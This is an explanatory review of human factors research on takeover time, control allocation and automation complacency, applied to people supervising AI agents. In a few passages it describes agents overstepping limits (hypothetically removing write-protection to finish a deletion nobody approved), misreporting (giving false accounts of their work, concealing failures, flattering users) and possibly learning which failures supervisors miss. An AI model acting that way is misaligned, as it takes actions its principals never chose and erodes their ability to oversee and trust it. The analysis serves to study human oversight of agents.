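# Human override and division of control in partly automated systems: what human factors research predicts about people working with AI agents

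## How control is divided between a person and a machine

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, and much of it concerns machines that do only part of a job. An autopilot holds a course while the crew decides where to land. A car steers itself along a motorway, but the driver has to take over at roadworks. In partly automated systems like these, a person usually stays responsible for the result and must sometimes step in. For decades psychologists and engineers have measured how well people do this in cars, cockpits and control rooms. The same problem now arises in programming and office work, where AI systems carry out tasks on a person's computer.

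Two imagined cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a car is steering and controlling its own speed on a motorway while the driver watches a film, as the car's maker allows. The lane markings ahead have worn away over a long stretch, so a chime sounds and a message tells the driver to take the wheel.

In the second example, a programmer has told an AI system to free up space on a company server. The system has listed the largest folders and picked one that looks unused but holds the only copy of last month's customer records. It now displays a command to delete the folder, with buttons for yes and no.

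### The terms

The programmer is working with an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model and tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in several steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how much an agent does without its user, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. The programmer has yes and no buttons because the agent's developer chose to include them. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools may stop for permission at every step.

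Control allocation is the division of a task between person and machine, including who has the final say. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated cars, deliberately avoids the word "control", partly because saying a driver "does not have control" could imply that the driver has no authority left, which may not be true. Machines that do much the same work can also differ in who has the final say. In normal flight, a pilot of an Airbus A320 cannot exceed certain limits of bank and pitch without switching off part of the flight computers. Pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner of the same period, could override its automatic protections by applying extra force to the controls.

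An override is a human act that stops, reverses or replaces what the machine is doing. A driver who brakes harder than the car is braking overrides it, and so does a programmer who refuses a proposed deletion and types a different command. For cars that assist with steering and speed together, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, about the weight of five litres of water. Machines also differ in how quickly they hand over control. Under SAE International's definitions, some highly automated cars may delay handing over, for instance until they have left a tightly spaced convoy. The stop delay is the time from a person's order to stop until the machine has stopped.

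A person and a machine can take turns controlling a task, which is called traded control, or act on it at the same time, which is called shared control. For example, a driver and a motor share control when both turn the steering wheel. Both imagined cases are traded control. The car drives and then the driver does, and the agent works, stops for a decision, and then continues.

The chime in the car is a takeover request, the machine's signal for the person to resume control. The programmer sees an approval prompt, an agent's request for permission before it takes one action. The two are superficially similar, but the driver has to start driving, whereas the programmer only has to judge the action, which the agent carries out if the programmer approves.

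Takeover time runs from a takeover request or critical event to the person's first deliberate control input. Researchers disagree about exactly when it ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found researchers using the same names for different intervals. They chose the first conscious input as the endpoint, rather than the driver's physical readiness to steer, because getting into position may be mostly a reflex. Experimenters usually detect that input as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent.

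The time budget is the time available before the machine reaches its limit or harm occurs. Subtracting one from the other gives the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Suppose the worn lane markings leave the driver eight seconds to take over. A driver who steers after three seconds has a buffer of five seconds, while one who steers after nine is too late and has a buffer of minus one. Liang and colleagues want the buffer to be positive but small, because a driver who gets a request very early may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

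The programmer's case differs because there is no deadline, and so no buffer to calculate, until the programmer clicks yes at the prompt. Suppose the deletion then takes forty seconds and erases the customer records in the sixth, which makes the time budget six seconds. A programmer who presses stop after ten seconds has a buffer of minus four seconds, even though the command is still running and most of the folder is intact.

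### Levels 2 and 3 in cars

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The important boundary for override is between levels 2 and 3.

At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and respond to whatever the car misses or handles badly, whether or not it gives a warning.

At level 3, the car does all of the driving, including monitoring the road, within the conditions its maker designed it for. The person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise but must respond to a takeover request or to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre.

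The film-watching driver is therefore in a level 3 car. A public chart from SAE International (2021) gives that driver's duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive." Carmakers have advertised systems between levels 2 and 3 as "level 2-plus". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, rejected the idea in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), saying that a car that drives itself "except sometimes it screws up" still needs a driver who pays attention. Wendling also thought it made no sense for a level 3 car to hand over control during an emergency. The car has to deal with anything urgent first.

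Level 2 requires the person to monitor, whereas level 3 requires only what the standard calls receptivity. A person can be receptive to a fire alarm, for example, without watching it, as long as they are awake and able to turn their attention to it when it sounds.

SAE International assigns these duties according to how the maker designed the system, regardless of what the person in the seat is doing. Someone who has fallen asleep in a level 3 car is still, by definition, the user who must respond. Most research on override is about the difference between the role a designer has given people and what they do in it.

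### Four arrangements for work with an agent

A person can work with an agent in at least four ways, each with a rough counterpart in driving and aviation.

| With an agent | In a car | In an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The person selects each action and the agent carries it out | The driver orders a lane change and the car performs it | The pilot sets a heading and the autopilot flies it |
| The agent proposes and the person approves | The car suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm | The flight computer holds a programmed descent until the pilot enables it |
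| The agent acts and the person may interrupt | The car gives notice and changes lane unless the driver steps in | The flight computer follows the programmed route unless the pilot changes it |
| Both work on the same plan or document | Driver and motor turn the steering wheel together | The flight computers reshape the pilot's stick movements |

The lane changes in the table come from UN Regulation No 171, which separates driver-initiated, driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres. When confirmation is required, the car must show the proposal visually, leave enough time for an answer and treat silence as a refusal. Even after the driver agrees, the car must not start the manoeuvre if something blocks the target lane or the reason for the manoeuvre has gone. An AI agent's approval prompt may lack such a second check. If the programmer approves the deletion and a colleague then moves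 something important into the folder, the command still runs unless a developer has planned for that case.

UNECE asks for at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. The first version of the regulation left most other rules for such manoeuvres blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in an online register of vehicle rules, a set of amendments meant to allow these manoeuvres has been adopted.

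In aviation, "management by consent" means that the automation waits for the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical step. "Management by exception" means that it goes ahead unless the pilot objects. Management by consent keeps the pilot informed of what comes next and gives them a chance to refuse, but aviation researchers saw as early as the 1990s that pilots might come to consent without much thought.

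Approving and interrupting make different demands on attention. A programmer who waits for approval prompts can do something else in the meantime, much like a driver at level 3, and needs only to notice the prompts and respond. A programmer who lets the agent run and relies on a stop button has to watch it, which is closer to level 2. The comparison with level 3 is imperfect because a driver who looks up can see the road, while the programmer sees only one line of text produced by many earlier steps that nobody was following.

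The comparison with cars is weakest when a person and an agent work together on a plan or document. Feng and colleagues describe a user who edits the agent's plan directly, keeps some of the tasks, works alongside the agent in a shared document and can take over its part at any time. This is a kind of shared control, but the user cannot feel the agent's actions the way a driver immediately feels the machine's force through the steering wheel. The Airbus A320 cockpit is a closer comparison. Its sidesticks stay still when the autopilot acts, so the pilots have to learn from their displays what it is doing, whereas the autopilot in older airliners visibly moved the control yokes. A writer likewise has to rely on the screen to learn that an agent has changed a paragraph three pages up.

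Feng and colleagues count five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator corresponds roughly to the person who selects each action, and the collaborator to the person who shares a plan. The consultant falls between approving and interrupting. This user can override the agent by pausing it and asking for changes, but may have no way to take over the work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same five roles to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, limits the approver's role to specified risky situations. An approver who sees one step in fifty follows much less of the work than one who approves every command. The labels are also used inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is the person and another in which it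 is the AI.

### Noticing, speed and quality

When something goes wrong, a study can measure whether the person notices, how fast they act, and whether the action is right. A person who does well on one of these may do badly on the others.

Noticing problems is the hardest part of control to observe. UN Regulation No 171 requires cars to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, but UNECE concedes that such monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention. Experimenters have to infer attention, for instance by staging a fault and seeing who reacts. The equivalent test for people supervising an AI agent is to insert a harmful command among harmless ones.

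A short takeover time may be a sign of haste. Liang and colleagues report that when time budgets are tight, drivers can take over quickly but drive poorly because they overreact. With longer budgets, they generally take over more slowly but better. A driver's first input also does not prove that the driver is ready. In the driving simulator experiments in *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022), people took over from automation in situations that were not critical. They could not cope with a lane change until about ten seconds after the transition began, although by the usual definition the takeover may have been complete well before that.

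Judging how well a person oversees an agent requires a standard for the right action. A fair test has to count good commands refused as well as bad ones approved, since a programmer who refuses every command avoids losing the customer records but never frees any disk space. Approval rates, which companies can read from their logs, are therefore a poor measure on their own, because a click on yes looks the same whether the programmer checked the folder or only wanted to dismiss the prompt.

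People who write about AI agents have already borrowed scales from human factors research. The TrustX framework traces its levels to a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operating undersea equipment, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels to the same scale. Such scales set out who is supposed to do what, but they don't estimate how often people will make mistakes, such as a tired programmer approving the wrong deletion.

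Predicting how people will behave with AI agents, and what mistakes they will make, requires findings about behaviour, but it is far from obvious which findings from cars, cockpits and control rooms carry over. The driver of a partly automated car and a programmer using an AI agent both depend on a machine that is right most of the time, and both are responsible for what it does. But the driver has seconds to react and can feel the car pull to one side, while the programmer may have all afternoon and gets no physical cue that something is wrong.

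## What theory predicts about people who supervise machines

### Dividing work by ability

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on the future of air traffic control that included a short list of what people and machines each do better. Researchers usually date the study of control allocation from that list. It includes six advantages for people: detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. It includes five for the machines of the time: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list to the letter gives each task to whichever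 party is better at it.

In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the list as a good description of what designers do, which is to automate a function once a machine performs it better. They also found warnings in the 1951 report that later writers had overlooked. Fitts and his colleagues advised "great caution" about expecting people to monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down, because an air traffic controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a short time beforehand. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual flying skill. Fitts came to dislike the list and in 1962 called it "trivial and somewhat misleading".

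Fitts's list is difficult to apply because machines' abilities keep changing. An AI agent that reads an unfamiliar error message and tries another approach is improvising, which Fitts listed as a human strength. Designers who keep following the list will leave people with whatever machines still do badly, and those tasks may not make up a job that anyone can do well.

### Four stages of a task

The list also assigns each task entirely to the person or the machine. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can choose the level of automation for each stage independently. In a car, for example, a reversing camera gathers information, and a parking sensor that beeps faster near a wall also analyses it. A navigation system selects a route, which the driver may ignore,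 and cruise control carries out the driver's choice of speed.

Designers who use the scheme first judge each choice by its effects on the person's mental workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

In another version of the full-server example, the agent lists the folders and marks those that look unused, so automation is high at the first two stages. The programmer then picks a folder to delete, so the third stage is almost entirely manual, and the agent deletes it on the programmer's order. With an approval prompt, the agent would also do most of the selecting, and the programmer would keep a veto.

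Having the final say over selection protects the programmer less than it seems to. If the agent's analysis has wrongly marked the customer records as unused, a programmer who trusts the list will carry the mistake into the selection.

An agent can also make further choices while carrying out an action. Suppose the server refuses the deletion because the files are write-protected. The agent may read the error message, work out the cause, decide to remove the protection and remove it. It has then gone through all four stages within what the scheme counts as the last one. The programmer chose only the deletion, so no person decided to remove the protection. An autopilot told to hold a heading has no comparable freedom, so having the human select an action and the machine execute it guarantees much less human control with an agent than with an autopilot.

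### The objection that automation changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the practice of dividing tasks between people and machines by ability. (MABA-MABA is the nickname of lists like Fitts's, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that moving a task to a machine changes the rest of the person's job, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine. For example, programmers who hand coding to an agent have to write instructions, read code they did not write and decide when to trust it. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking whether the person or the machine should do each task and to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?"

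In 2008 Parasuraman and colleagues replied to critics who had mocked their scheme as "abracadabra" and dismissed situation awareness, mental workload and trust as folk concepts that no evidence could refute. They argued that all three are viable and help predict how people and complex systems perform. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of partnership between people and machines give no definite answer about whether to automate a particular function, which also makes them hard to prove wrong.

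This last point is strong. The programmer's employer has to decide whether the agent may delete files without asking, and advice to make the programmer and the agent get along does not settle that. But most of the evidence offered by the scheme's defenders comes from simplified tasks. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move towards real operating environments. Dekker and Woods seem right that the job changes, but the scheme is still useful for specifying which part of the job has moved, so that someone can make a forecast and check it.

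### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation changes an operator's job. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators keep variables such as temperature and pressure within limits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators' main duties are then to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

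Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

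The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People detect fewer rare events as a watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they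 are.

If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, even an attentive person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, someone supervising an agent that issues thirty commands a minute has two seconds to check each one. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" and concluded that where people must follow the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a rate that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

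Bainbridge advises that a machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. She also argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Stopping an AI agent is harmless in some tasks and risky in others. A writer can pause one halfway through revising a draft and lose nothing, but stopping one in the middle of moving a database may leave the data only partly moved.

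Bainbridge also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. That is mildly encouraging for a programmer who has hours to consider a single deletion.

### Poor feedback or passive people

A flight crew did not notice that one wing was losing a large amount of fuel. The autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel, in plain view of all three crew members. They discovered the leak only after the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading. Norman (1989) used this case in *The "Problem" of Automation* to argue that poor feedback was at fault and that "overautomation" was being wrongly blamed.

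Norman, a cognitive scientist, imagined a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. The captain has stopped flying in both cases, but the first officer would probably mention having to correct the aircraft more and more, while the autopilot would not. Norman thought autopilots had reached an awkward middle level of intelligence. They could replace a pilot in normal conditions but could not handle every abnormality or report it to the crew. He thought designers should make them either simpler or more capable.

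Norman also gave an example showing that people can be cut off from what is happening without any automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and had not answered the first officer's warnings. The first officer suspected nothing because this captain rarely answered anyway.

These illustrations are persuasive, but they consist of a few incidents and a thought experiment. Norman planned to run the thought experiment as a real experiment, but so far had only taken part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a simulator. The second officer in that session missed the turned wheel despite having read the original incident report.

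An AI agent can now make the sort of remark that Norman wanted from an autopilot, such as reporting that it has tried the same step five times and that something seems wrong. But the fuel leak shows that people also overlook information in front of them, and Norman worried that a machine might comment so much that it becomes like a nagging back-seat driver. The control wheel really had turned, but an agent's account of its own work can be false.

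In a later essay on automated cars, Norman argued again that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because it works for hundreds or thousands of hours and its supervisors become complacent. This explanation differs somewhat from one based on poor feedback, since better feedback may not help a person who has stopped looking.

In the engineer Mica Endsley's account, a person is out of the loop when they no longer follow the task closely enough to step in well. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control people had kept made a major difference, and they most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Endsley and Kaber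 (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, then explored intermediate levels of automation, which other researchers had suggested as a way to keep operators involved.

The two accounts lead to different designs. If poor feedback is the cause, the agent's developer should show the programmer more clearly what each folder contains and when someone last used it. If passivity is the cause, clearer information will not be enough, and the programmer should perhaps choose a folder before seeing the agent's choice, though this takes longer. Bainbridge's point about logs suggests that giving people something to do won't help unless it makes them think.

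### A rule for choosing between person and machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to decide whether a person or a machine should do a particular job of detecting failures. Both will sometimes miss a failure and sometimes raise a false alarm. The rule is to choose whichever has the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, that cost is:

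expected cost = P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

P(miss) is the probability that a real failure goes undetected, and P(false alarm) is the probability that a normal case sets off an alarm.

For an agent that proposes commands, a failure is a harmful command, a miss is letting it through, and a false alarm is blocking a good one. Suppose that 1 per cent of commands are harmful. A person misses 30 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of good commands. An automatic checker misses only 10 per cent but wrongly blocks 5 per cent. Each false alarm costs 5, in whatever unit the company uses. If a miss costs 1,000, the expected cost per command is:

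person: 0.01 × 0.30 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 5 = 3.10

machine: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 5 = 1.25

The machine is clearly better. But if a miss costs only 10, because the company can restore a deleted file within minutes, the person's expected cost falls to 0.13 and the machine's to 0.26, so the person is better. With these figures, the two are equal when a miss costs about 74. The company could therefore reasonably have a person check harmless edits and a machine check payments, the opposite of what many people would expect.

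The company could also use both and block a command whenever either one flags it. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 3 per cent of harmful commands but block 6.9 per cent of good ones.

| Cost of a miss | Person alone | Machine alone | Either may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Using both gives the best result when misses are expensive and the worst when they are cheap. However, the figure of 0.64 depends on the person continuing to check as carefully as before. If automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or silence in place of one's own check, leads the person to stop looking whenever the machine flags no problem, the expected cost returns to 1.25 and the company is paying for a reviewer who adds nothing.

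A designer can put numbers into the formula, but the rule also needs psychology because the person's miss rate is not fixed. It may change with how rare failures are, how long the person has been watching and what the machine is doing.

### Six predictions

These theories make the following predictions about people who supervise machines. Each could be wrong for people who work with AI agents, because that work differs from driving or flying.

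1. Reliable machines and long watches lower detection. This follows from the vigilance decrement and from the complacency that Norman feared. It may not hold for agents that make mistakes often enough to keep people suspicious, or for people who only answer occasional prompts. Mackworth's half hour also applies to displays where little happens, while an agent may produce many steps a minute, so its supervisor is more likely to be overloaded than bored. Errors without a fixed pattern make things harder in another way, because experience does not teach the supervisor where to look.

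2. More automation helps routine work and hurts recovery from failure. Laboratory experiments have tested this trade-off directly. Reversible actions are the most likely exception. A programmer who can restore yesterday's version of a folder doesn't need to understand what went wrong before repairing the damage. An email to a customer, on the other hand, cannot be unsent. An agent may also be able to help repair its own mistake, which a failed autopilot cannot do.

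3. Hidden changes of state cause surprise and wrong inputs. An automation surprise is an event in which the machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what was expected. One cause is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which of its operating states a machine is in. The user of an agent can ask in ordinary language what it is doing, which might prevent some surprises. But language is less exact than a lever with marked positions. A user who writes "clean up the old files" may not find out until later whether the agent took this to include the archive.

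4. People away from the task need longer to return, most of all the first time. An agent that has stopped for approval will wait while its user reads a written record of the work, so a slow return may cost time without causing harm. Someone who runs several agents at once is worse off, since each prompt may concern a different task. Practice in returning to one of them may not help much with the next, and every return could be like the first.

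5. Shared control keeps people engaged but brings conflict and dependence. When a person and an agent share a document, a conflict may go unnoticed for days, because nothing pushes back as a steering wheel does. Software can keep both versions, however, so the disagreement does not have to end with the stronger party winning. Dependence seems just as likely with agents, because a person who always starts from the agent's draft gets little practice in starting from nothing.

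6. Unused skill declines. This could fail if reading an agent's work exercises the same skill as doing it, and there is no skill to lose when people use an agent for something they never learned. They may simply never acquire it.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects much of the current evidence for the sixth prediction. The closest case is a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. After doctors began using AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. This fits the prediction, but the study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. Gan and Gan also report simulator evidence that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-flying skills better than the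 mental skills that manual flight requires. If so, people who supervise agents have particular reason to worry, since nearly all their work is mental.

Gan and Gan add a reason why human skill can decline even without laziness or complacency. While an automatic checker is working well, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so a company that minimises its costs may sensibly pay for less practice. In their numerical illustration, the best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. The company using it then keeps no routine practice and catches only 21.5 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75 per cent in a company with the weakest checker. These figures come from a mathematical model, so they show that the effect is possible, not that it is common. Nuclear regulators do not leave this decision to each company, and in the United States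 a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply several of these predictions to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone using an agent wants to finish a job but must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces more text about its plans, tools and intermediate results than the user can read. After many approval prompts, the user stops paying close attention and relies on shortcuts, such as whether a plan sounds confident. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's knowledge fresh. Mitchell and colleagues call on both developers and employers to take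 measures including breaks, regular work without AI, and prompts that make users record their own view before seeing the agent's.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on human reactions. If a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, training may favour agents that write smooth, oversimplified plans, which make careless approval more likely. An agent could also learn which failures its supervisor is unlikely to notice.

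The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues do cite evidence that supervising agents is difficult and often shallow. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some felt so distant from the code that they struggled to fix simple problems. Users have also complained publicly that checking agents is mind-numbing. These reports support the part of the argument about attention, though people who write complaints are not a representative sample.

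The claim that abilities decline over time rests mostly on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. These people were writing, not supervising an agent, and a difference measured during a task does not show a lasting loss of ability. Much of the remaining support comes from Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators, which makes a decline plausible. But Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that measured how well the same people supervised agents at the start and again months later.

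The slogan also combines three problems that are better kept separate. A user may be tired after two hours of approval prompts, an expert may lose skill over several years, and a beginner may never gain it. A night's sleep cures only the tiredness, which is also the only one of the three that clearly comes from overseeing. The expert loses skill by no longer doing the work, which would presumably happen even if nobody supervised the agent.

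The feedback loop is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential". They cite research on chatbots that flatter their users and on agents that conceal failures, but give no example of the whole loop occurring. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and take this as a sign that human feedback will become a less reliable corrective. But this trend would also weaken the loop, because tired people's approvals would have less influence on training.

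Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. This is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't rule out improvement with practice. For example, a programmer who has seen fifty bad deletions may well get better at spotting them.

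One of their proposed remedies, planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many each supervisor catches, could help to settle the question. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The planted errors would therefore have to be few, and supervisors would need to know in advance that some errors would be planted. If rested supervisors caught fewer after six months than at the start, while colleagues who still did the work by hand did not get worse, this would be direct evidence of decline in people who supervise agents.

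## Driving experiments on the time needed to take over

### A trial in a simulator

Most of what researchers know about takeover time comes from driving simulators, where a late takeover can't injure anyone. In a typical trial, the volunteer sits in a real car body, or at a desk with a wheel and pedals, and first learns to switch the automation on and off. The automation then drives along a projected motorway while the volunteer does something else, such as playing a search game on a tablet. After several minutes, a tone sounds and an icon appears on the dashboard. The volunteer looks up at the road, takes hold of the wheel and then steers or brakes. When volunteers have only a few seconds to take over, they look at the road within a second of the tone on average, and their hands reach the wheel a little under a second later.

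The simulator records every movement of the wheel and pedals, and researchers commonly use thresholds of 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent braking to identify the driver's first deliberate input. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) chose these thresholds in *“Take over!”* because smaller steering movements only keep the car steady and lighter braking hardly slows it.

Gold and colleagues studied how early a car must warn a driver who is paying no attention to the road. They recruited 32 BMW employees, with an average age of 28, and told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it requested a takeover. The car drove for about 14 minutes at up to 120 km/h while the participants played a visual search game on and off. A vehicle ahead blocked their view of a crash in the right-hand lane. When the car requested a takeover, this vehicle swerved aside,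 revealing the wrecked cars either 5 or 7 seconds away. The middle lane was free, so participants could either stop or drive around the crash. Each person faced the crash only once, because practice would have changed the result.

Four participants noticed the crash early, which left 28. Those given 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. For those given 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. Liang and colleagues measured takeover time to whichever input came first. It averaged 2.10 seconds in the 5-second group and 2.89 in the 7-second group, leaving average buffers of 2.90 and 4.11 seconds. The 7-second group therefore used about 0.8 of its two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 left for the manoeuvre.

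### 129 studies together

The groups in that experiment were small, and the participants, young employees of a carmaker, were not typical drivers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Zhang and colleagues gave each mean the same weight, whether it came from 20 people or more than 100.

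The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation came from what the experimenters asked people to do. In the slowest condition, drivers had a countdown of 60 seconds. Drivers who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. A single figure for takeover time is meaningless without a description of the situation.

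Differences within a study are more informative, because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with being alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
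| A visual activity with the hands free, compared with no activity | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

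Watching a film on a fixed screen delays drivers' takeover only slightly, while using a handheld phone delays it by more than a second. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms from the device to the wheel takes longer than noticing the request and working out what it means. They recommend forbidding handheld activities wherever a driver might have to take over urgently, and suggest a mounted screen instead.

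The overall average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a driver who has never been asked to take over before, because people get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so many of the 520 means include second, third and later takeovers. The practice effect supports the prediction that the first return to a task is the slowest. However, the second takeover came in the same session or in a repeat of the same scenario, so the effect does not show that one takeover makes a driver quicker months later.

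Six studies compared younger and older groups, in one case with average ages of 20 and 70, and found no consistent difference in takeover time. Across all the studies, older groups were somewhat slower (a correlation of 0.22), but older volunteers also tended to take part in different kinds of experiments, and the effect disappeared when Zhang and colleagues accounted for other factors. The lack of a clear age effect is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over as soon as they can and by getting less absorbed in other activities.

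### Why people take longer when they have longer

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Heikki Summala's distinction between the ability to act quickly and the motivation to do so, which comes from his 2000 review of braking by ordinary drivers. A driver with 3 seconds has to act at once, but one with 20 can first check the mirrors, move the seat forward and get comfortable. The averages fit this explanation. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when a collision was imminent or the experimenters had asked for the fastest possible reaction, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable risk of a collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure.

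Not every experiment shows the effect. Liang and colleagues list experiments that compared several time budgets, including those led by Clark, Dogan, Huang, Shahini and Wu. The buffers in the last column are the time budgets minus the mean takeover times.

| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Time budgets (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Mean buffers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.90, 4.11 |
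| Clark | 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 2.43, 5.59 |
| Dogan | 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.72, 5.20 |
| Huang | 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.25, 5.21 |
| Shahini | 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 2.95, 5.55, 7.40 |
| Wu | 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.93, 4.02, 7.53, 11.92 |

With a longer budget, Huang's participants took hardly any longer to take over, and Clark's were slightly faster. Wu's participants took longer as the budget increased to 11 seconds, then became slightly faster with budgets beyond that. But in all six experiments the buffer grew with the budget, so people did not use up all the extra time before acting.

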